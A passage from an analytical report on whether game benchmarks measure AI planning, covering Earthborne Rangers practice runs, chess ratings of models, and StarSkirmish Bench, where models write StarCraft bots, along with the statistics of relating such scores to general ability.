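The last column matches a 24-card deck that loses one card per round in addition to fatigue. For the two models, the value is 24 divided by 3.1. They had about half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives.

The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI counted 32 basic types of deck. Each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to reach the ones that counted.

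A strategy guide by an experienced player raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI later wrote a guide with more specific instructions and found a larger improvement. The models may therefore be better at following a good strategy than at discovering one.

The expert score comes from one person's memory of a recent playthrough. Epoch AI guesses that new players would score between 0 and 8, so the models may play better than many beginners. The results date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

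On chessbenchllm, Gemini 3.1 Pro's best rating is more than 1,600 points above GPT-5.5's, yet neither model learned from practice in Earthborne Rangers. A model can therefore play chess like a strong club player and still fail to improve at an unfamiliar game, though two models are too few to show that the skills are unrelated. Chess ratings don't measure learning from practice, because testers normally start each game afresh and test the skill the model already has.

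### Writing programs that play StarCraft

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests strategy less directly. A model has one hour to write a program, or bot, that plays StarCraft, a real-time war game in which players cannot see areas they have not scouted. During that hour it can run practice games, read reports on them and revise its code. Each model writes five bots this way. Each bot then plays 18 games against every opponent in a fixed set of ten competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots.

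GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall win rate in October 2026, but its bots won only 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest opponents, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. That win rate is equivalent to a gap of about 450 Elo points. The result shows how far a model can get in an hour against bots that people have worked on for years, and does not show that GPT-6 Astra is a poor strategist.

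Practice was the best predictor of a model's score. Models that played more games against the seven strongest bots during the hour generally wrote better bots, although Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots. The model's bot plays the final games, and the model makes no moves in them. The score therefore depends on programming, choosing useful opponents and learning from defeats.

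The earlier version, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), calculated Elo ratings from a tournament of 62 bots, 50 of them written by language models. The new version instead uses win rates against the roster, for much the same reasons that favour fixed engines in chess. But win rates are comparable only while the roster stays the same, and the number of competitive human-written bots has already risen from nine to ten.

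McPheeters's results also show that correlations between tests can be unstable. In September, StarSkirmish scores correlated strongly with four programming benchmarks. Less than three weeks later, with different models, software and reasoning settings, the scores no longer closely matched those on one of the four, Terminal-Bench 4.0, though they still matched results on olympiad programming problems and unusual machine-learning tasks. The rank correlation with a widely used index of general ability was only 0.26, but with nine models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so a strong relationship remains possible.

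The three kinds of test measure different things:

| | Chess rating | Earthborne Rangers | StarSkirmish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | One move at a time | Decks, card plays and notes | A program that plays for it |
| Likely familiarity | Very high | Low | Moderate |
| Practice during the test | Usually none | Up to 30 playthroughs | As many games as fit in an hour |
| Hidden information | None | The order of the cards | Areas not yet scouted |
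| What the score is relative to | Rated engines | The game's 21 objectives | A fixed roster of bots |

### A game rating as one indicator among several

Kolasani and colleagues defend chess as a test of long-term planning, and a test can be useful without measuring strategic ability on its own. A chess rating can reveal weaknesses that mathematics and programming scores do not, such as losing track of a situation that changes with every move.

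If a developer says that a model can handle any complex reasoning task, a low chess rating under a fair setup is a counterexample. The rating does not show that the model plans badly in general, because the weakness may be specific to chess.

We can conclude less from high ratings, but comparing them is informative when training is held constant. For example, Gemini 3 Pro played chess far better at high reasoning effort than at medium. If both settings use the same underlying model, extra chess data cannot explain the gain, so longer reasoning must have improved its play. A tester could check whether longer reasoning also helps in Go, Earthborne Rangers and newly invented games. Gains in all of them would be reasonable evidence of better planning across games, but not of better negotiation or management.

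Testing the full inference would require chess ratings, general ability scores and results on a real planning task for the same models. Researchers could then calculate the partial correlation between chess and planning, controlling for general ability. They would need about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 to detect one of 0.3. The chessbenchllm table is long enough, but many of its entries are the same model at different reasoning settings.
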